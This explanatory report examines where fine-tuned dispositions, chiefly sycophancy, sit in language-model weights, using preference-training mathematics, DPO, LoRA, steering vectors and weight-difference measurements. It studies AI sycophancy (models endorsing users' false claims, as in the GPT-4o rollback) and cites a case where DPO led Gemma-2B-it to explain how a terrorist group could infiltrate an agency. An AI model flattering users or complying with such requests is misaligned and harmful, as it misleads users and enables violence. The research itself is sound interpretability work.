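# Where fine-tuned behavioural dispositions are located in model weights and how they can be edited

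## Fine-tuning, behavioural dispositions and what "location" can mean

Fine-tuning trains a working language model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. It alters the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine what the model writes. Much of a model's manner comes from fine-tuning, including how polite it is, which requests it refuses, and how readily it gives way to a user who disagrees. This report calls such tendencies behavioural dispositions. Researchers have tried to find where in the weights a disposition is located. Anyone who wants to remove a bad habit from a model, or keep a good one while changing something else, needs to know what to change and what to leave alone.

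In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) trained three open chat models of 4 to 8 billion weights, each on about 7,000 generated conversations in which the assistant confirms whatever the user claims about geography. Half of the claims were true and half were false. After training, the models also endorsed false claims from other domains. Because the training data covered only geography, the models had picked up sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is mistaken, rather than wrong facts about the other domains.

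Fine-tuning changed nearly all of their weights, because it attached a small correction to every linear matrix in the network. Knowing this does little to help someone who wants to understand the habit or remove it. A more useful account of where the habit is located requires some vocabulary, and then some care about what "where" means.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. Any disposition has to show up in these probabilities, because they are the model's only output.

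*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts in which sycophancy shows up in a single token. In one example, the model correctly answers a four-choice science question with (D), helium, but switches to (B), hydrogen, when the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)". The prompt ends with an opening bracket, so the difference between the two responses appears in the probabilities the model gives to the four letters.

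How far those probabilities must move depends on where they started. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, define the gap as the lead of the model's own answer over the answer the user suggests, in log-probability:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

The push is the amount by which the user's remark shrinks the gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Say the model gives helium a probability of 0.8 and the user's suggestion, hydrogen, 0.1. The gap is log 8, about 2.1. A push of 1.5 leaves the answer unchanged, and a push of 2.5 reverses it. A fine-tuned model may therefore switch more often because user opinions produce a larger push, or because its original gaps are smaller. A modest shift in probabilities can also look like a complete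 change in behaviour to someone who sees only the answers.

Inside the model, each token starts as a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the case of Llama-3.1-8B. The vector passes through a stack of layers (32 in that model), and each layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and writes to it by addition. Writing x for the stream at one token, a layer does two things in turn:

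x′ = x + attention(x)
x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention part consists of several heads. Each attention head compares the current token with earlier ones, gives each earlier token a share of attention, and copies a mixture of their information into the current token's stream. In the helium example, the user's opinion is at earlier positions, so it can affect the last token only through these heads. The heads use two vectors from each earlier token, a key (which is used to compute how much attention the token gets) and a value (the information to copy). Programs store these pairs in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

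The MLP, or feed-forward part, works on one token at a time. It is a sum over thousands of neurons. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, write it out for models of the GPT-2 type:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Neuron i has a vector kᵢ that determines when it fires and a fixed vector vᵢ that it adds to the residual stream when it does. The function σ converts the match between x and kᵢ into the neuron's activation, which scales vᵢ. If vᵢ points in the same direction as the vector for some word, firing makes that word more probable. Newer models compute the activation with an extra gate, but it still scales a fixed vector.

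A neuron might fire when a user has stated an opinion, and its vᵢ might raise the probability of "Yes". Fine-tuning could make the model more agreeable by changing kᵢ so that the neuron fires on more prompts, or by changing vᵢ so that the neuron raises that probability more. It could also change only earlier layers, so that the neuron receives a slightly different x and fires more. The neuron would then make the model more sycophantic even though its own weights had not changed.

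### What training does to the weights

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example prompts with the responses it should give, and adjusts the weights to make the tokens of those responses more probable. The geography models were trained this way. Preference training instead relies on comparisons between responses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the reinforcement-learning version, in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and the update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI published this explanation after its GPT-4o update of April 25, 2025 flattered users so noticeably that the company began withdrawing it three days later. It suspected that several changes had contributed, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Another method, direct preference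 optimization (DPO), trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

Sycophancy appears to have causes beyond preference training, long suspected as the main one. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response human raters prefer. But Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three open model families and found that at least 92% of the preference-trained models' sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues also tested models with no fine-tuning and found that all of them showed some deference to a claim in the prompt.

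Here, "base model" means the model before the fine-tuning under study, even if it had already been fine-tuned for chat, as the three models above had. The weight difference, written ΔW for a single matrix W, is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's, so it contains only what the last step changed. If the base model already had most of the machinery for agreeing with people, ΔW may contain a small adjustment to that machinery but not the machinery itself, which a search through ΔW would then miss.

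Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. The geography models used a cheaper method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced, low-rank adaptation. It leaves W fixed and adds a correction made from two thin matrices,

ΔW = s · B · A,

where s is a scaling constant, A has r rows and B has r columns. Here r is a small number that the experimenter picks. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, r = 32 means training about 262,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million.

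The number r limits the rank of ΔW, which is the number of independent directions along which the matrix acts. A rank-one change has the form ΔW = b aᵀ. Applied to a stream vector x, it gives b (a · x), so it adds the direction b in proportion to how much of the direction a is present in x. In a sycophantic model, a might represent "the user has asserted something" and b "agree". A rank-32 change is a sum of 32 rank-one changes. Loos and Eberle add a rank-32 change to every linear matrix, which makes 224 in Llama-3.1-8B.

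### Dispositions, facts and skills

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way across many different prompts. A fact is a particular association, such as who starred in which film. A skill is an ability, such as turning written Georgian into phonetic symbols. Fine-tuning can instil all three, and people often treat findings about one as if they applied to the others.

One difference shows up in measurement. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard model of a capability, in which the chance of success on a task rises steadily with the ability θ:

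P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

In this formula σ is the S-shaped logistic function, b is the difficulty of the task and a sets how sharp the rise is. More ability never hurts. For a propensity, their word for a disposition, they multiply two such curves,

P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b_low)) · σ(a(b_high − θ)),

so that success is likely only inside a band. Sycophancy fits this well. A model with too much of it endorses hydrogen. A model with far too little would hold on to a wrong answer after the user had pointed out the mistake. An editor who works on a disposition is usually trying to turn it to the right level, and deleting it outright could be a failure of its own.

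We might also expect the weights to hold the three differently because each requires the model to store a different amount of information. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, made artificial facts out of lookup tables, each with 100 entries that assign a random digit to a pair of digits. Five new tables contain 500 random digits, or about 1,660 bits, and the weights have to store all of them because no rule can shorten them. Their artificial skill was to carry out calculations with a branching structure using tables the model already knew, which requires a new procedure but no new entries. Sycophancy may require neither new facts nor a new procedure. A chat model can already write "Yes, that's right", and Loos and Eberle note that for many of their tasks, a plain instruction in the prompt produces about the same behaviour as fine-tuning.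 In those cases, training only has to make the model do without the instruction what it would already do with it. That could be a very small change, though training won't necessarily find the smallest one.

Tang and Yang also compared the weight updates. The updates for facts were almost perpendicular to those for the skill, with cosine similarities between 0.004 and 0.046. In the one model they analysed by depth, the fact updates fell mostly in the last layers and the skill updates in the early and middle ones. I would rely more on the depths than on the angles, because two unrelated vectors with millions of entries are nearly perpendicular anyway, and perpendicular updates can still alter the same weights. The low similarities are better judged against the 0.64 to 0.82 found between two updates for the same skill under different training objectives. None of the updates was for a disposition,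 so the experiment makes it plausible that different kinds of learning change the weights in different ways, but it doesn't show where sycophancy would be located.

These kinds are hard to separate in practice. A model that endorses a false claim about chemistry might be sycophantic or might not know any chemistry. Chen and colleagues therefore keep only questions that the model answers correctly when no opinion is present, and Yao and colleagues also use such questions to test for sycophancy. The errors a model makes on these questions when an opinion is present are much closer to pure disposition.

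### Four senses of "located"

In the most literal sense, a disposition is located in the weights that fine-tuning changed. Anyone with the weights from before and after fine-tuning can compute the changes exactly by subtraction. But the result includes every change that training made, including any unrelated to the behaviour.

In a second sense, a behaviour's location is the internal activity (in heads, neurons, or vectors in the residual stream) that carries it from prompt to answer when the model runs. Activity that merely accompanies the behaviour is easily mistaken for this. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes an attention head whose attention shifted more than any other's when a prompt induced sycophancy, yet removing the head barely changed the output. Researchers therefore use activation patching, in which they copy activity from one run into another and observe the effect. Copying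 from the fine-tuned model into the base model tests whether the activity is sufficient for the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether the fine-tuned model relies on it. Neither test shows whether a component produced the information or only passed it on, because, as Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, a patch overwrites everything that had flowed into that point from earlier layers. For this reason they swap weights between the models, which can give a different answer from swapping activity at the same spot.

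Location can also mean the place where an edit is enough to produce or suppress the behaviour. Chen and colleagues, for example, cut sycophancy substantially by switching off a few early attention heads. Such an edit may work far from the weights that training changed, because it can block information that the behaviour depends on.

In the fourth and most demanding sense, a disposition is located in whatever would have to change to remove it permanently, so that it does not return under unusual prompts or after a little more training. Suppressing a disposition does not guarantee that it has been removed in this sense. Lee and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 less toxic and found that the neurons that promote toxic words were almost unchanged and easy to reactivate.

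The answers can diverge widely, as a made-up model shows. Suppose a late-layer neuron makes the model write "You're right" whenever an agreement signal in the residual stream exceeds 1. In the base model, a stated opinion produces a signal of 0.8 through attention heads learned in pre-training, so the neuron stays off. Fine-tuning then strengthens ten other heads so that each adds 0.03. The signal reaches 1.1, and the model agrees with any stated opinion.

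The weights that fine-tuning changed are in the ten heads. The activity that carries the behaviour is in the signal, most of which was there before fine-tuning, and in a neuron whose weights did not change. One can stop the behaviour by switching off the neuron, subtracting 0.2 from the signal in any layer on the way to it, or restoring four of the ten heads, which lowers the signal to 0.98. But even restoring all ten heads does not ensure lasting removal, because the signal returns to 0.8 and any later training that adds slightly more than 0.2 will bring the behaviour back. Preventing this would require weakening the older heads, which do not appear in the weight difference.

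The geography models are a less clear-cut example, but their sycophancy can still be located in more than one way. Fine-tuning changed the weights in every linear matrix, while Loos and Eberle found that the sycophancy depended largely on the KV cache, and that giving a fine-tuned model the base model's cache could suppress it. Their experiments did not test whether anything would remove it permanently.

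### Two senses of "distributed"

Researchers tend to call a disposition "distributed" when they fail to find it in one place. The word can mean that the fine-tuning change is spread over many weights or that it acts along many independent directions, and either can be true without the other.

In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-one change b aᵀ with no zeros in a or b alters all 16.8 million weights, but it responds to only one input direction and writes to only one output direction. Changing every diagonal entry and nothing else alters just 4,096 weights, one in every 4,096, but the change has the maximum rank, 4,096, and affects the output for every nonzero input. LoRA updates resemble the first case. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports updates closer to the second, which left about 70% or more of the weights unchanged and still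 had almost full rank.

This difference determines which edits can work. Everything the rank-one change adds to the matrix's output lies along b, so an editor can cancel it by removing that single direction, whereas restoring individual weights would take millions of repairs. An editor can completely undo the diagonal change by restoring 4,096 numbers, but not by removing a single direction.

Rank can mislead as a count of directions, though, because adding a trace of random noise to a matrix gives it full rank. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports one such count, in which a supervised fine-tuning update reached 97% of full rank and pure noise reached 99.6%, even though the update was much more concentrated than the noise. Rank also describes only one matrix at a time, so rank-one changes to 224 matrices could write 224 different directions into the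 residual stream or all write the same one.

The rank of an update can also differ from the rank of the disposition. The models also learned a topic and a style of reply from the geography conversations, and these take up directions in ΔW alongside the sycophancy, so a high-rank update may contain a disposition that needs only one direction. The low rank of a LoRA update is not evidence about sycophancy, because the experimenter set the limit on rank before training.

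## Preference training as a shift in output probabilities

The objective of preference training depends only on the probabilities a model gives to responses, so two models with the same probabilities get the same score, however much their weights differ. The objective also places no limit on the rank of a weight update. For an idealized model that can represent any probabilities, a short calculation gives the exact result of training.

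### The optimum of a penalised reward

In the reinforcement-learning version, a reward r(y) rates each response y to a given prompt. A model trained on reward alone would end up giving all its probability to the top-rated response, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

maximise: average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the base model's distribution over responses, π is the fine-tuned model's, and the average is over responses drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the same responses. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

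To find the best π, define a candidate,

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never above zero and reaches zero only when π equals π\*, so the candidate is the optimum. Ideal training therefore multiplies each old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. For any two responses a and b, Z cancels:

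log[π\*(a)/π\*(b)] = log[π₀(a)/π₀(b)] + (r(a) − r(b))/β

Suppose a user states a mistaken opinion and the model has two possible answers, a sycophantic one with probability 0.30 and a correct one with probability 0.70. The sycophantic answer's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. Preference training raises the log-odds of the sycophantic answer by 1/0.5 = 2, from log(0.30/0.70), about −0.85, to about 1.15. Its probability is then 0.76, so the model now agrees with the user most of the time.

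Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this formula (with β standing for the reciprocal) in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to work out when training on human feedback makes a model more sycophantic. If p is the base model's probability of a sycophantic answer, the change in that probability contains the factor p(1 − p), so it is small when the base model is nearly certain of the correct answer. With p = 0.01 instead of 0.30, the same shift of 2 in log-odds raises the probability of the sycophantic answer only to about 0.07. Counting wrong answers would therefore show a large effect on the question with p = 0.30 and almost none on the one with p = 0.01, although training moved the log-odds equally on both.

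When the pressure from the reward is weak, training increases sycophancy if sycophantic responses have a higher reward on average, and reduces it if they have a lower one. When the pressure is strong, a few sycophantic responses with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if the average is lower, because training weights responses by the exponential of their reward. Shapira and colleagues found that gaps in reward between agreeing and correcting were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tested.

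### The DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, turns the same formula around. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) treats the model itself as an implicit statement of the reward, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the steps. Solving the optimum for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z.

A standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a rater prefers response w to response l as σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ is the logistic function. Only the difference in reward matters, so the awkward term with Z drops out. DPO then adjusts the weights to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

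L = −log σ( β [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] ).

The square bracket is the shift in the log-odds of the preferred response against the dispreferred one. In the example above, a reward difference of 1 means that raters choose the sycophantic answer σ(1) = 73% of the time. DPO's average loss over many such comparisons is lowest when β times the shift equals 1, so the shift is again 2 and the probability again 0.76. If the raters chose the sycophantic answer every time, the loss would keep falling as the shift grew, and the final size of the shift would depend on when training stopped.

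### When the preferred response loses probability too

With only two possible answers, a shift in log-odds determines both probabilities. Real models have many possible responses, so the DPO loss constrains their probabilities much less. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to a preferred response, 0.30 to a dispreferred one and 0.40 to a third that appears in no training pair. Training might move these to 0.48, 0.12 and 0.40, or to 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75. The loss is the same in both cases because the preferred response is four times as probable as the dispreferred one. But in the second case, the preferred response has lost a third of its probability, and the third response has gained what the other two lost.

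Preference training can make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one while lowering its absolute probability, which *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls likelihood displacement. At the extreme, DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both responses in a pair toward zero, according to *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026). *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes two related patterns: "squeezing", in which probability concentrates on outputs the model was already confident in, and "valley collapse", in which the probability of already unlikely outputs falls disproportionately far.

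The cause lies in the weights that the two responses share. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, that is, the directions in weight space that raise each of them fastest. From a theorem of Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, it follows that one small DPO step changes the log-probabilities by

preferred: c (‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)
dispreferred: c (g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

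for some positive c. The difference between the two changes is c‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the margin always widens or stays the same. But the preferred response itself falls whenever g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². If the gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and an inner product of 1.5, the preferred response changes by −0.5c and the dispreferred one by −2.5c. Pushing the second response down drags the first down with it.

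This overlap is common in real preference data. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a pair from the UltraFeedback dataset in which the preferred answer is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the dispreferred one is "Dan got coke out of the cooler". In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, g_w · g_l was positive for 71.4% of test pairs. After DPO, the average log-probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred responses fell, even on pairs the model had not trained on.

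When preference training lowers the probability of some outputs, which others gain depends largely on how probable they already were. Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a small Qwen model and trained it with DPO to prefer five correct answers to five incorrect ones. They left the model's most probable answer out of these pairs. DPO raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect ones, as intended, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer.

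DPO can make a model more likely to give a response that appears in neither half of a training pair, and that response can be harmful. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* describes a case from Razin and colleagues in which the chat model Gemma-2B-it at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. DPO moved probability away from refusals, and the model then complied. Similarly, a developer who uses DPO to train away flattery could produce a behaviour that appears in neither half of the training pairs. The pairs are therefore a poor guide to which disposition the model has acquired, and anyone trying to locate that disposition inside the model should first measure the model's behaviour.

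### Which tokens change

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a shift in the total must come from particular tokens. In 2023 Lin and colleagues proposed finding these tokens by running the base model on a response written by the fine-tuned model and checking how highly the base model ranks each token at its position. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) and *The Imitation Game* (2026) both use this method and count a token as shifted if it falls outside the base model's top three. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response.

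More recent measurements come mostly from training for mathematical reasoning, where a program checks the answers and no human preferences are involved. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared a 32-billion-weight base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on such problems. At each position in a fine-tuned model's responses, the team computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance from 0 to log 2, between that model's next-token distribution and the base model's. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for the model trained with a recipe called DAPO, and at more than 98% for the one trained with SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe.

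The differences were largest on average near the start of a response, shrank through the middle and rose a little at the end, although individual responses had large differences throughout. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model changed many more positions. *The Imitation Game* similarly found that supervised fine-tuning shifted a broader set of tokens than reinforcement learning did, including many words related to formatting and description.

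The Qwen team also tested whether the few large differences mattered. It let the base model write and substituted the fine-tuned model's choice only where the two distributions differed strongly. For SimpleRL, about 38 substitutions per response, under 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy from 8% to the fine-tuned model's 25%. Substituting about 29 of the base model's tokens per response into the fine-tuned model's output lowered accuracy to 8% again. DAPO had produced a larger gain, from 8% to 44%, and reproducing it took about 280 substitutions.

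At the strongly shifted positions, the fine-tuned model's top token was already among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. This fits the exponential formula, in which training multiplies existing probabilities, so a response that starts near zero needs a very large reward to become common. These results do not show that preference training for politeness or agreement is equally sparse. Supervised fine-tuning on the same model produced less sparse changes, so sparsity depends on the training method.

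A uniform change inside the model could also produce sparse changes in output that look like rare, targeted corrections. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the log-odds of the base model's most likely token by 2 at every position. Where that token had a probability of 0.5, it drops to 0.12. Where it had 0.9999, it drops only to about 0.9993, and the divergence is close to zero. The Qwen team found that the unchanged positions were mostly ones where the base model had been confident, which is consistent with this explanation. But DAPO also changed the most likely token at some positions where the base model had been confident, which a uniform change of moderate size could not do.

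### The same shift from one layer or from thirty-two

The last step from the residual stream to the probabilities is simple enough to show why outputs cannot settle where a disposition is located. Call the residual stream at the last token, after the final layer and a rescaling, the final hidden state h. Each token y in the vocabulary has an output vector e_y, and its probability is

p(y) = exp(h · e_y) / Σ exp(h · e_y′),

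where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take the logarithm for two tokens and subtract. The sum is the same for both, so it cancels, as Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, show step by step:

log p(y₊) − log p(y₋) = h · (e₊ − e₋)

The log-odds of two next tokens are therefore linear in h. If y₊ is the first token of the sycophantic answer and y₋ is the first token of the correct one, training produces the shift of 2 in their log-odds by raising h · v by 2, where v = e₊ − e₋.

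But h is the sum of the token's starting vector and what each layer added to it. With the rescaling factor held fixed, h · v is a sum of one number per layer. In a model of 32 layers, a single layer might contribute an extra 2 and the rest nothing, or each layer might contribute an extra 0.0625. Either way, the total is 2 and the sycophantic answer has a probability of 0.76. The training objective has the same value for both models, and we can't tell them apart by questioning them in this situation.

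An intervention can distinguish the two models. In the first, undoing the change in the one responsible layer returns the probability of the sycophantic answer to 0.30. In the second, undoing the change in any one layer lowers it only from 0.76 to about 0.75, and an editor would have to restore 19 of the 32 layers to make the correct answer more probable again. An experimenter who tested the second model's layers one at a time could easily conclude that none of them mattered.

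Real components can also push in opposite directions on the same input. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found this in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* by switching off attention heads and other components one at a time and measuring how much each had raised or lowered a chosen preference. DPO rearranged these effects considerably and could weaken the opposing ones, but some remained. A net shift of 2 may therefore combine a gain of 5 in some components with a loss of 3 in others, or it may come from weakening a component that used to suppress the behaviour.

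The same group also produced the behaviour by intervening elsewhere in the model. It froze the base model and trained small controllers, with between 256 and 16,384 adjustable numbers, to alter the outputs of a few selected components. The results were competitive with DPO on three tasks: answering from supplied evidence, writing with a given sentiment, and summarising. The two methods used different training data and amounts of computation, so the results can't establish which is better. Still, altering a few components can produce a similar shift in preference without changing the model's weights, whether or not DPO works this way.

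The shift can also occur without any change to the model's weights. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that this amplifies behaviours that are common among high-reward responses, much as training does. In the running example with N = 4, the program returns the sycophantic answer unless all four draws are correct. The probability of that is 0.70⁴, or 0.24, so the user again gets a sycophantic answer 76% of the time.

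Although the objective leaves the location open, the training procedure may favour some locations. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) shows that a single gradient step taken directly on the residual stream would add a vector at every layer. Ordinary training adjusts weights instead, but its gradients also pass through all the layers. It is therefore reasonable to expect, by default, that full fine-tuning spreads the change over many layers. However, the argument does not give the size of the change at each layer, and a few layers could still account for most of the change in behaviour.

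### When a weight change acts like a steering vector

A contribution to h · v is a change in activity. Training changes weights, but these changes also affect activity. A rank-one change b aᵀ adds (a · x) b to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input. This acts like a steering vector, which an experimenter adds to a model's activity to change its behaviour, except that its strength depends on x. If a · x is about the same for every prompt, the weight change acts like an ordinary steering vector of fixed strength.

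Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put the common methods into one formula. For a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix and adds a constant vector, the change in output is

Δh = m₁ ΔW x + m₂ Δb,

where m₁ and m₂ set the strength. Fine-tuning a chosen layer can use both terms. LoRA uses the first, with ΔW of low rank, and a steering vector is the second alone. They trained all three kinds of change at one middle layer of two chat models, on tests that included power-seeking and psychopathic personality traits, and then turned the strength up and down.

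The curves had similar shapes. When the added vector was small, the log-odds of the target behaviour rose linearly with its strength, as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) had derived by assuming that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. At higher strength, the curves bent and then flattened. The models' ability to write coherent, relevant text was best near zero strength and declined as the strength moved away from zero in either direction.

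Even for small changes, steering cannot reproduce every weight update. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares the two inside the gated MLP used in most current models. Two of the MLP's matrices determine how strongly each neuron activates, and a third, W_d, contains the vector that each neuron adds to the output when active. To a first approximation, steering the MLP's input has the same form of effect as changing the first two matrices. Changing W_d adds another term, ΔW_d times the neurons' activations, which steering the input cannot reproduce but steering the output can.

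A second gap comes from the residual stream. An MLP layer turns the stream x into x + F(x). Fine-tuning F's output weights can change F(x) but not the x added to it, whereas steering applied after the addition acts on the sum and cannot treat the two parts separately. Adila and colleagues prove that each method can therefore compute functions that the other cannot. Their steering was more flexible than a fixed vector because the amount added depended on the input. Applied after each layer, it came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average across the tasks tested, while training 0.04% as many parameters. Training weights and steering together beat either method alone by up to 3.8%.

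An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from earlier tokens to determine how much information to take from each. Changing the matrices that compute the queries or keys therefore changes how much the head takes from each earlier token. Jafari and colleagues train low-rank changes to the attention matrices and show that the effect on each match depends on both tokens involved. So although ΔW is fixed, the vector it adds to the residual stream can differ in both direction and strength between contexts. This matters for sycophancy because the user's opinion can affect the answer only through attention.

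### Does DPO add a single direction?

*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO changes a model roughly as if it had added one vector, the same for every prompt, to the final hidden state h. The argument starts from the linear formula for log-odds. When the two responses are single tokens, the DPO loss depends on h only through h · v, so its gradient with respect to h is a multiple of v, and every step moves h along v. If v were about the same for all training pairs, these steps would add up to a single steering vector.

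To test this, they trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on two public preference datasets and recorded the final hidden states of the base and DPO models on the same held-out prompts. The shift in hidden state on each prompt was nearly parallel to the average shift, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. The matrix with these shifts as its columns had a second singular value typically less than a tenth of the first, so one direction accounted for almost all of the change. Subtracting the average shift from the DPO model's hidden states nearly restored the base model's behaviour.

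The experiment supports a common direction better than the derivation does. The vector v is the difference between the output vectors of two tokens, so "Yes" versus "No" gives a different v from "helium" versus "hydrogen". Jafari and colleagues point out that the formula alone gives no common direction when the tokens vary, and that treating the direction as fixed relies on a local approximation. For longer responses, the formula is exact only at the token where the two responses first diverge, because after that the model is continuing two different texts and has two different hidden states. *D-STEER* also uses "preference vector" for both the difference in output vectors and the average measured shift. The cosines concern the average shift and do not establish that the two are the same.

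It is uncertain how general the result is. Jafari and colleagues trained their attention changes on preference data covering many concepts and compared the resulting shifts with ordinary steering vectors for 150 concepts in six models. The two matched well for broad changes, such as switching the language or output format, and less well for concepts such as how to frame an argument. A general increase in politeness may well resemble the broad changes. Sycophancy requires the model to detect the user's beliefs and agree with them, so a single fixed vector seems less likely to capture it fully.

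Even if the near rank-one result holds generally, it describes activity at the end of the network, not the weight change ΔW. Changes to hundreds of weight matrices, or to just one, could produce the same final direction. The result therefore narrows down what someone editing the model might subtract from the hidden state, but not which weights they would have to restore.

### What it means to call a habit a probability shift

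A habit's effect can be correctly described as a shift in output probabilities, though the habit itself may be more than that shift. From this description, an editor can work out how large a correction to make (a shift of −2 in the running example). It also explains why the same habit can dominate answers to uncertain questions and hardly appear in answers to easy ones.

But this description fits any fine-tuning. For any fine-tuned model π, if the reward of each response is defined as β log(π/π₀), the formula for the optimum gives back π exactly. Every fine-tuned model is thus the optimum for some reward, including one that has memorised a telephone number. Describing habits as probability shifts therefore does not distinguish them from facts or skills, so it cannot show that the weights hold them in some special, shallow way.

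*D-STEER* claims in its title that preference training teaches models "to behave, not to believe", but the linear formula cannot support this. If a model says hydrogen to flatter the user while still representing helium as correct, its final hidden state must move toward the output vector for hydrogen and away from the one for helium. The same shift must occur if the model has come to represent hydrogen as correct. Telling the two cases apart would require looking at earlier layers, or asking about hydrogen in a setting where nobody has expressed an opinion.

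A complete record of a model's outputs is also not enough to predict how the model would respond to further training. Each update depends on the gradients with respect to the weights, and these can differ between two models that assign the same probability to every output. The one-layer and 32-layer models could therefore behave identically now but lose their sycophancy at quite different rates when trained on the same corrective data.

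## Measuring the difference between weights before and after training

Outputs cannot establish where a disposition is located, so the next step is to examine the weights. Anyone can compute ΔW, the difference between the weights before and after training, for an open model. Choosing what to measure is harder, because the same ΔW can look scattered by one measure and highly concentrated by another.

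### Four measurements of a small matrix

Suppose fine-tuning changed a 2 by 2 matrix by the following amounts, in thousandths, with a semicolon between the rows:

ΔW = [4, 2; 2, 0]

The usual measure of the difference's size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here it is √24, or about 4.9. Training changed three of the four weights. The difference has rank 2, the highest possible for a 2×2 matrix, because neither row is a multiple of the other.

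The fourth measurement is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one changes:

ΔW = σ₁ u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term maps one input direction v to one output direction u. All these vectors have length 1, the u's are perpendicular to each other, and so are the v's. Each term's singular value σ is its strength, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. In the example, the singular values are 4.83 and 0.83. Their squares add up to 24, the squared size, so the first term accounts for 23.3/24, or 97%, of the squared size.

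This small update therefore changes most of the weights and has full rank, yet acts almost entirely along one direction. Stable rank, which is the squared size divided by σ₁², reflects this better than ordinary rank does, and is 1.03 here. Truncating ΔW to its top direction keeps only the first term, [4.12, 1.71; 1.71, 0.71]. The truncated version changes all four weights, including the one that training did not change.

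### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of public models before and after reinforcement learning, which they define to include DPO. Across seven algorithms and ten models, training left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged. DPO left 81.4% unchanged in the 8-billion-weight version of Tulu and 95.2% in the 70-billion-weight version. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

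The changed weights were spread throughout the model, with a similar share in nearly every matrix. Only the normalisation layers, which rescale the residual stream, hardly changed. In all four models with reported ranks, the updates to individual matrices averaged more than 99% of the maximum rank.

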